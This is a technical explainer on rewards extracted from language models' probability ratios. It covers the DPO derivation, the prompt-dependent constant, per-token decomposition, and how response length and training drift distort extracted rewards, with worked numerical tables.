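# Response length and tokenization in rewards extracted from language models

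## How a reward is read from a language model's probabilities

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, including every answer it could write to a given question. Developers train the model first on a large body of text and later, in many cases, on a reward, which is a number that represents the quality of an answer and often comes from human judgements. Training on a reward raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. Anyone who can compute the probabilities before and after this training can infer a reward that would account for the change. This is called an extracted reward or, in most of the literature, an implicit reward. It is usually calculated as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, a form that *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes as canonical and widely used.

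People who download a model rarely get the reward function used to train it, so extracting a reward from the model is useful. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) combine models already trained on other rewards to predict what training on a new reward would produce. When those other rewards are unavailable, they estimate the rewards from the models' probabilities. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the extracted reward in place of a separate reward model, which avoids further annotation. Both uses need a number that tracks the reward and does not simply grow with the amount of text.

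### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and a special token that ends the response. It writes one token at a time. At each step it takes the prompt and the response so far and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Models that work this way are autoregressive. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it:

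$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before $y_t$. In reinforcement learning, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses. Extracting a reward requires two distributions, the trained policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model that training started from.

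Human judgements mostly enter training as preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, without scoring either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such choices, so that it outputs a number $r(x,y)$ for any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then train the policy to produce responses with high rewards.

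### The optimal policy and its inversion

Maximizing the reward alone could push the policy a long way from the model the developers started with. The RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A larger weight $\beta$ penalizes $\pi$ more heavily for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

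This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Both parts of the objective are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their total repairs that. With $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ as the total, the repaired distribution is

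$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the first part contains $\pi$. It is at most zero and reaches zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, which makes $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the training method of the same name (DPO), contains the full derivation and then turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

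$$r(x,y)=\beta\Big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\Big)$$

The first logarithm minus the second is the log-ratio, because it equals the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms.

A case with one rewarded answer shows how the pieces fit. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), on models that follow hints, a synthetic training task gives a reward $R$ whenever the model picks the hinted answer and nothing otherwise. The optimal policy then adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of that answer and keeps the others in their old proportions. Suppose a question has three possible answers and $R/\beta=\ln 4\approx 1.386$:

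| Answer | Reference probability | Reward ÷ β | Optimal policy | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hinted) | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.5 | 0.916 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1875 | −0.470 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3125 | −0.470 |

Each log-ratio is lower than the reward divided by $\beta$ by 0.470, which is $\log Z$ for this question ($Z=1.6$). Answer A's log-ratio is 0.916 instead of 1.386, and the two answers with zero reward have negative log-ratios, as if training had penalized them. They lost probability only because A gained some. The difference between A's and B's log-ratios is still correct because the $\log Z$ terms cancel.

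### The prompt constant Z(x)

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for real responses, because it sums over every text the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Conversely, adding any constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$ and the factor cancels. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, in a discussion of prompt difficulty, that a prompt's average reward can therefore be changed arbitrarily without changing its optimal policy. If a response to a cooking question has a log-ratio of 3 nats and a response to a legal question has a log-ratio of 1 nat, we can't tell from these values which response has the higher reward.

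Economists and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, encountered this problem long before language models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. When two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, data on that behaviour cannot distinguish them, however much one collects. For a language model, if one treats a whole response as a single action and knows $\beta$, the reward is undetermined only by one constant per prompt, which does not affect the differences between responses to the same prompt.

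Hamidieh and colleagues remove the constant by centering. They sample several responses to each prompt, compute the log-ratio of each, and subtract the average for that prompt. They center the reward in the same way and compare the two centered values. If the three answers above are weighted equally, centering gives 0.924, −0.462 and −0.462 for both the column of log-ratios and the column of rewards divided by $\beta$.

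Centering subtracts an average, so it removes only what the responses to a prompt have in common. When two responses differ in length, any part of the log-ratio that grows with length also differs between them, and centering does not remove that difference.

### What β fixes, and who knows it

The optimal policy depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. A reward of 1 with $\beta=0.1$ and a reward of 10 with $\beta=1$ produce the same model, so the probabilities alone determine the reward's relative gaps but not its scale. People outside the developer often don't know the $\beta$ used in training. Hamidieh and colleagues let the fitted weights in their regression absorb the unknown factor, which works because they need each reward only up to a multiple. Ranking responses to the same prompt doesn't require knowing $\beta$ either, as long as it is positive.

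The size of the extracted reward depends on $\beta$, which papers define and set differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) writes the optimal policy with $e^{\beta r}$, while most of the literature uses $e^{r/\beta}$, so its $\beta$ is the inverse of the usual one. The value also varies within one convention. The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, so a given log-ratio represents a reward five times as large in summarization.

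### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair contains a choice and no number, so a statistical model has to connect the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

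The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

RLHF fits a reward model to this formula and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips the reward model. It puts $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, in the place of each reward. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant drops out of the difference and the unknown $Z(x)$ does no harm. What remains is a loss that training can minimize directly on the preference pairs:

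$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta S(y_w)-\beta S(y_l)\big),\qquad S(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $S(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$, and the subscript $\theta$ marks the policy being trained. The loss falls when the preferred response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected response's.

The cancellation also works outside text and with more than two responses. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it for image generators. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) extend it to rankings of several responses, where the constant multiplies every exponentiated score and cancels again.

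Yamashita and colleagues also state that for any fixed policy, whether trained well or badly, $\beta$ times its log-ratio is a reward for which that policy is exactly optimal. Extraction therefore always returns a reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* applies the same calculation to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, models from two different companies, to find the reward that would turn the first into the second, although no such training ever took place. Whether an extracted reward matches the one actually used in training depends on how close training came to the optimum. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with finite capacity and imperfect optimization may not reach that optimum.

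*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's $\beta$ equals the weight of the KL penalty divided by a scale for the noise in annotators' choices. The usual formulas set that noise scale to 1. If it has a different value, $\beta$ times the log-ratio measures reward in units of annotator noise.

Kruzhilov also points out that the gradient of the DPO loss carries a factor of $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ makes the updates small. Lowering $\beta$ can therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model, although $\beta$ is commonly read as a penalty that, when lowered, lets the policy move further. When he trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on preference data with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence from the reference model was highest at intermediate values of $\beta$. It reached 0.83 per token at $\beta=0.002$ but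 only 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, and at very small values the policy barely moved.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule: training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient falls below a tolerance $\tau$. The extracted reward gap between the two responses is then $\log(\beta/\tau-1)$. With his estimate of $\tau\approx0.0006$, the same annotations give a gap of about 0.85 at $\beta=0.002$ and 2.75 at $\beta=0.01$. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, partly hide the effect. Kruzhilov does not dispute the location of the optimum, but his results mean that the size of an extracted reward can reflect the training settings as well as the annotators.

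### One term per token

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log-ratio therefore splits into one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This is an identity and holds for any two models that cut the text into the same tokens. A response of four tokens shows the arithmetic:

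| Token | Policy | Reference | Ratio | Per-token term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.470 |
| Whole response | 0.144 | 0.048 | 3.00 | 1.099 |

The trained policy is three times as likely as the reference model to write this response. The log-ratio is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ nats, so at $\beta=0.1$ the extracted reward is 0.11, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If training left the probability of another response to the same prompt unchanged, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 53% chance that an annotator prefers this response to the other. At $\beta=0.5$, the same probabilities would give a reward of 0.55, plus the prompt constant, and a 63% chance.

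Some methods treat each term as the reward for its token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* discusses one that trains on a single label per response, correct or incorrect, and then scores unfinished responses by the sum of their terms so far. The paper warns that the two steps are mismatched, because training constrains only the total for the full response and not the partial sums.

It is unclear whether the total still measures reward when responses differ in length. In classical RLHF, the reward model gives one number for the finished response, however long it is. The extracted reward is instead a sum over tokens, so in *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the DPO comparison with $N$ terms for the preferred response and $M$ for the rejected one. Suppose the four-token response competes with an eight-token response in which each token is 15% more likely under the policy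 than under the reference model. The longer response totals $8\ln1.15\approx1.12$ nats and wins narrowly, although its average per token is about half that of the shorter one. Annotators might really prefer the longer response, or a small error in each term may have added up over the extra tokens. Dividing by length might seem the natural way to correct such an error, but it brings its own assumptions.

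## Why the sum over tokens is exact at the optimum and drifts away from it

For the optimal policy, the sum over tokens equals the reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it needs no correction for length. Trained models only approximate the optimal policy, and even a tiny average error per token can add up to more than the reward over a long response.

### What each term measures at the optimum

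An unfinished response has no reward yet, but some openings lead to good endings more often than others. For a prefix $s$, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, define the value as

$$V(s)=\beta\log\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the reference model's possible completions of the response. Before the first token, the value is $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$, the prompt constant. Once the response is complete, only one outcome remains, so the value is the reward.

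The optimal policy gives each complete response its reference probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Adding this up over all complete responses that begin with $s$ shows that the optimal policy is $e^{(V(s)-V(x))/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to write $s$. To isolate one token, divide this factor for the prefix that includes the token by the factor for the prefix without it. With $s_t$ as the prefix before token $t$, the result is

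$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive a more general version in which each token can also earn its own reward, which is added to the right-hand side. Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side an advantage, a measure of how much an action improves the expected outcome. A token's term is positive if the token makes a good ending more likely and zero if it changes nothing.

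Adding up the terms cancels almost everything. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends of the sum survive:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(x,y)-V(x)$$

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The number of tokens $T$ has no effect on the right-hand side.

Suppose a correct answer to a question earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that is right half the time. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 22,026 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, $Z$ is about 11,014, and $\log Z\approx9.31$. Every correct answer has a log-ratio of $10-9.31\approx0.69$, which is almost exactly $\ln2$, because the optimal policy doubles the probability of each correct answer. Every wrong answer has a log-ratio of about −9.31. The table shows two four-token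 answers that share their first two tokens. The percentages are the reference model's chances of ending with a correct answer from that point.

| Tokens written | Correct answer: chance | Term (nats) | Wrong answer: chance | Term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| 1 | 60% | 0.182 | 60% | 0.182 |
| 2 | 30% | −0.693 | 30% | −0.693 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.099 | 5% | −1.791 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.105 | 0% | −7.005 |
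| Total | | 0.693 | | −9.307 |

A correct answer of 5,000 tokens has 5,000 terms, and they still sum to 0.69. Their average is 0.00014, so most of them must be close to zero or cancel each other.

Some evidence suggests that trained models approximate this pattern. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. For a post about a $38,000 job offer, they took a correct summary, changed the salary to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, and computed the term for every token. The terms changed at the two errors and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the annotators had only compared whole summaries. They show just a few such examples, which illustrate the theory but don't measure how well it holds.

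Even at the optimum, the token terms are only one of many ways to divide the reward. We can add any function of the next prefix to each term and subtract the same function of the current prefix, and these changes also telescope in the sum. Rafailov and colleagues show that all token rewards that differ in this way lead to the same optimal policy and the same preferences between complete responses, which depend only on the total rewards.

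### The equal-reward test

Two responses to the same prompt share the constant $V(x)$, so the difference between their log-ratios determines the difference between their rewards, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes. If the rewards are equal, the log-ratios must be equal, even if one response is a hundred times longer.

Anyone with both models can test this on questions with checkable answers by sampling many complete responses to a prompt, sorting them into correct and wrong, and computing the log-ratio of each. Within each group, the log-ratio should show no trend with length. If it rises by 0.01 nats per token among the correct answers, the policy is not optimal for a reward that depends only on correctness.

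Such a trend doesn't by itself show that training went wrong. The developers may have used a reward that also penalized long answers, so two correct answers of different lengths earned different rewards. Or the tester may have chosen the wrong reference model. The sum also has to include the token that ends the response. Without it, the telescoping stops one step early and leaves a value instead of a reward.

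A cruder check needs only the range of the reward. The constant $V(x)$ lies between the lowest and highest reward, so the absolute value of any log-ratio at the optimum is at most that range divided by $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, log-ratios must lie between −10 and 10 nats. If a response has a log-ratio of 40 nats, the policy is not an exact optimum for any such reward, whatever the response's length.

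Preference data rarely permits the full test, because nobody knows which pairs have equal rewards unless the annotators were also able to declare ties.

### Errors that accumulate with length

Away from the optimum, each term has some error $\varepsilon_t$, and the errors add up along with everything else:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)-V(x)}{\beta}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t$$

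Let the error on each token have mean $\mu$, the per-token drift, and variance $\sigma^2$. The total error over $n$ tokens then has mean $n\mu$ and, if the errors are uncorrelated, variance $n\sigma^2$.

With $\mu=0.01$, the policy's probability for each token is about 1% too high relative to the reference model's. This error is too small to notice in a single token, but a wrong answer 1,000 tokens longer than a correct one gains 10 nats, which cancels the gap between correct and wrong answers in the example above. With 2,000 extra tokens, the wrong answer is ahead by 10 nats.

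Random errors grow more slowly than the drift, because their standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt n$. If $\sigma=0.1$, the standard deviation and the drift are both 1 nat at 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about 3.2 nats and the drift is 10 nats. Averaging over many responses reduces the random errors but not the drift, so a larger sample makes the dependence on length easier to see.

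*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) ran DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and recorded the terms of 200 fixed samples at 15 checkpoints. The correlation between the noise at neighbouring positions was below 0.05 at early, middle and late stages of training. A correlation of 0.05 between neighbours alone would raise the variance of a long sum by about 10%, so $n\sigma^2$ is a good approximation when correlations are local. It would fail if the noise were weakly correlated across the whole response. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of tokens is hard to detect, but it would make the variance about eleven times as large in a response of 1,000 tokens.

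The noise also varies from token to token. Zhao and colleagues estimated it at each position from the variance of the term over the second half of the checkpoints. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy, which is high where many tokens could plausibly come next. A response with many open choices therefore accumulates more noise than a predictable one of the same length, such as a list in a fixed format. The estimates include only error that fluctuates between checkpoints, so they miss any error that stays the same throughout training, as a steady drift might.

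The terms also take a long time to settle. Of the 20% of tokens with the largest terms in absolute value early in training, only 56% were still in the top 20% late in training. Chance would give an overlap of 20%, so the early terms carry some information, but token rewards extracted from an early checkpoint differ substantially from later ones. Zhao and colleagues also report that the ranking of the tokens gradually approaches that of the final checkpoint. Some of this is automatic, since the final checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself. The final checkpoint also may not be near the optimum, since training lasted a single epoch on 2,000 samples.

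Their own method weights tokens differently during training, according to the size of the term and the reference entropy. These weights break the telescoping. If the third token in the table above counted double, the gap between the correct and the wrong answer would grow from 10 nats to about 12.9, and two correct answers that became certain at different points would no longer have equal totals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normalizing constants at each position no longer cancel between two responses, and call their objective an approximation. They limit the effect by keeping the average weight within each response at 1.

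### How the sign depends on who wrote the text

The average term at a given position depends on which model or person chose the token. If the author picks tokens from a distribution $q$, then for any prefix $s$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

with all distributions conditional on $s$. The average is positive when the policy predicts the author better than the reference model does. If the policy is the author, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ vanishes and the average is at least zero. If the reference model is the author, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ vanishes and the average is at most zero.

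Suppose that at each position the reference model assigns two tokens probability 0.5 each, and the policy assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. On text from the policy, the average log-ratio per token is $0.6\ln1.2+0.4\ln0.8\approx0.0201$. On text from the reference model, it is $0.5\ln1.2+0.5\ln0.8\approx-0.0204$. Over 1,000 tokens, the total log-ratio therefore averages +20.1 nats on text from the policy and −20.4 nats on text from the reference model.

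Even the optimal policy can have a positive average log-ratio. In the question-answering example, its average is about 0.69 on its own answers and −4.31 on those of the reference model. These are totals for the whole response, and the limit of 10 nats applies at every length, so the average per token has to shrink as responses get longer. In the example with two tokens, the average per token stays at 0.02, so the expected total passes 10 nats after about 500 tokens, which no reward between 0 and 1 could produce at $\beta=0.1$.

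Long responses from the policy can have lower log-ratios than short ones, even though the average term is non-negative at every step. That average is over the next token, given what the policy has written so far, whereas sorting complete responses by length uses information about how they ended. Suppose a reference model ends its response at each step with probability 0.1 and a policy does so with probability 0.2, while all their other choices are identical. On text from the policy, the average term per step is $0.2\ln2+0.8\ln(0.8/0.9)\approx0.044$. Each step at which the response continues contributes $\ln(0.8/0.9)\approx-0.118$, and the last step contributes $\ln2\approx0.693$. A response that ends at the first step therefore has a log-ratio of 0.69, and one that ends at the eleventh has −0.48.

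The dependence on a response's author helps explain why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO training, even though one would expect them to become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the usual preparation, in which developers train the model to imitate the preferred responses and then use it as the reference model. The preferred responses resemble text from the reference model, so their average log-ratio should become negative as the policy moves away from it. In their experiment on Reddit summaries, the extracted rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell after this preparation, while the gap between them grew. Without it, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. The argument predicts the direction of the fall but not how it is distributed over tokens, which matters when comparing responses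 of different lengths.

### The shift that DPO leaves free

Because the DPO loss contains only the difference between the two log-ratios, it stays the same if both of them fall by 5 nats. An example by Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair says that B is better than A. These two policies, with numbers chosen for illustration, have the same loss:

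| | A | B | C | Log-ratio of B minus that of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Both responses lose probability overall | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.981 |
| A and B keep their combined probability | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.981 |

In the middle row, A and B have lost probability to C, which no annotator saw, and C now has a higher extracted reward than B. In the last row, C has a lower extracted reward than B. A shift common to both responses in the training pair cancels when they are compared with each other, but not when someone later uses the extracted reward to compare a training response with a new one.

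A per-token shift cancels within a pair only if the two responses have the same length. Suppose every term in both responses falls by $c$ nats. A preferred response of $n_w$ tokens loses $cn_w$ and a rejected one of $n_l$ tokens loses $cn_l$, so the margin changes by $-c(n_w-n_l)$. When the lengths differ, the shift affects the DPO loss exactly as a preference for the shorter response would.

Im and colleagues measured how large such shifts are. They trained several models on UltraFeedback and computed the terms over more than 55,000 response tokens for each of the two models below. N-DPO is their modified version of DPO.

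| Model | Training | Mean term (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | −0.30 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | N-DPO | −0.48 | 1.57 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | DPO | −0.16 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | N-DPO | −0.38 | 1.35 |

A mean of −0.30 is 30 times as large as the drift of 0.01 in the earlier example and has the opposite sign. If it applied equally to all responses, a response 100 tokens longer than its rival would lose 30 nats. At $\beta=0.03$, the value selected for this model, that is 0.9 units of reward, which would lower the longer response's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 29%. The mean is not all error, because an optimal policy can also have negative terms on text by other authors. Separating the error from the rest would require knowing the true rewards.

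The fall is spread very unevenly across tokens. For Mistral under DPO, 4.9% of the tokens had terms below −2, with an average of −4.09, which works out to about 68% of the total fall. For OLMo, 1.8% of the tokens account for a similar share. The remaining tokens still average about −0.10 nats for Mistral and −0.05 for OLMo. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most terms lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest term in a response was typically around −10. Drift therefore looks like a small, widespread decline plus occasional large drops. The total still tends to grow with length, because a longer response has more places for a large drop, but a handful of tokens can make two responses of equal length differ by many nats. The token that ends the response can be one of these. It accounts for 37 of OLMo's 1,016 large drops, so leaving it out of the sum can change the result noticeably.

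Im and colleagues explain the large drops by the gradient. The derivative of a log-probability is the derivative of the probability divided by the probability itself, so tokens that the model considers very unlikely dominate the update. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss that holds the combined probability of the two responses near its original value:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

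Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, used because the probability of a whole response shrinks exponentially with length. N-DPO also uses length-normalized log-ratios in the main part of the loss.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty worked as intended, keeping the preferred responses near their original probability and making the large drops smaller. In the other two models, the mean term was further from zero with N-DPO than with DPO. The selected N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs, so this comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, but it shows that the penalty does not reliably remove drift. N-DPO did better than DPO for all three models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers. Length normalization may account for part of this improvement. When Im and colleagues kept the normalization and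 set $\lambda$ to zero, the length-controlled win rate was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower than with the penalty.

A more direct way to remove the freedom is to set a target for each log-ratio. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives the loss of one such method, Cal-DPO, which adds squared penalties for the distance of the preferred response's log-ratio from $1/(2\beta)$ and of the rejected one's from $-1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ the targets are +5 and −5 nats. They apply to the whole response, so a uniform drift per token would raise the loss even for pairs of equal length. But the targets are the same for every prompt, whereas the log-ratios at the exact optimum depend on $Z(x)$. In the question-answering example, the optimal log-ratios are 0.69 and −9.31.

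Even with a perfect optimizer, the training pairs may not determine the reward. Hong, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the DPO loss can have several minimizers, only one of which gives an extracted reward with the required linear relation to the true one. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still fail the equal-reward test.

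### Models trained in several stages

So far the reference model has been the one from which preference training started. People who download a finished model often have only the base model to compare it with, and developers usually train in several stages in between. With $\pi_0$ as the base model and $\pi_K$ as the final one, the log-ratio splits by stage as well as by token:

$$\log\frac{\pi_K(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)}$$

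All intermediate models cancel, so this is exact whatever happened in each stage. If every stage had reached the optimum for its own reward $r_k$ with its own penalty weight $\beta_k$, using the previous model as its reference, the total would be $\sum_k r_k/\beta_k$ plus a constant for the prompt. A stage with $\beta=0.01$ would then count ten times as much per unit of reward as one with $\beta=0.1$, and multiplying the total by a single $\beta$ could not restore both rewards to their original scales.

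One stage is normally supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and so makes their vocabulary, tone and layout more likely. Since this stage involves no comparisons, its contribution to the log-ratio does not reflect annotators' choices. The formula for text from an author $q$ implies that the average term on text like the example answers is positive if fine-tuning brought the model closer to their author. Almost every token carries some trace of style, so the gain can be spread across the whole text.

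Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.05 nats per token on text in the right style, and preference training then separates a good answer from a bad one by 10 nats. If the good answer has 200 tokens and the bad one has 500, fine-tuning adds 10 nats to the good answer and 25 to the bad one. The bad answer therefore leads by 5 nats when measured against the base model, while the good answer leads by 10 when measured against the fine-tuned model. Preference training was perfect in this example, so the length effect comes entirely from the choice of denominator.

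The fine-tuning contribution can be described as a reward for resembling the example answers, since any log-ratio is a reward for which the policy is optimal. To find out what the annotators preferred, one needs the model from immediately before preference training and should check whether the developers replaced the reference model during that training.

### Token length and feedback length

A response of 2,000 tokens contributes 2,000 terms to the sum, but the annotator judged it only once. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes token length, the number of tokens in a response, from feedback length, the number of units that the preference model compares separately. In DPO the feedback length is always 1.

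Their method, ADPO, starts by writing the reward of a response as a sum of rewards for its successive prefixes:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{T'}r^*(x,y_{\le i})$$

Here $T'$ is the feedback length. Every reward has such an additive decomposition. The simplest one places the whole reward on the last prefix and zero on the others. ADPO then applies the Bradley–Terry model to each unit. For units of one token, the loss is

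$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\sum_{i}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_i\mid x,y^w_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_i\mid x,y^w_{<i})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid x,y^l_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_i\mid x,y^l_{<i})}\right)$$

DPO adds up the terms first and applies the logistic function once, so a large advantage at one position can make up for a disadvantage at another. ADPO applies the logistic function at every position, so it penalizes each position where the preferred response is behind.

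The telescoping sum helps to locate a weak point in the theory behind ADPO. Oi and colleagues show that a per-token term can match any prefix reward up to a shift that depends on the preceding text. These shifts add up over the response and, unlike differences in value, don't have to cancel. Suppose the first token decides whether the answer is right and the remaining tokens follow automatically. If the decomposition places the whole reward on the last token, a model that weights each token only by its own prefix reward won't favour the right first token, and by the last token only one continuation is possible. The model therefore stays the same as the reference model, with a log-ratio of zero for right and wrong answers alike. If the prefix rewards are the differences in value from the start of this section, the same procedure gives the optimal policy. The proof by Oi and colleagues that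 ADPO preserves the optimum normalizes over complete responses, whereas a language model normalizes at every token, so the choice of decomposition matters more than the proof suggests.

Finer feedback improved results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 64.4% with DPO and 68.1% with ADPO using 256 units per response. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model rose from 40.3% to 45.8% with 128 units. ADPO also raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones more clearly than DPO did, which suggests a smaller common shift. Oi and colleagues did not test whether equally good responses of different lengths end up with equal log-ratios.

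The terms also changed over the course of training on mathematics. Early on, the gap between preferred and rejected responses was largest in the middle and later parts of the response. It then moved towards the beginning, and by the end of training it was concentrated in the last portion, where the answer appears. By then the variance was small throughout. This is broadly what we would expect near the optimum if the answer often remains uncertain under the reference model until the last steps.

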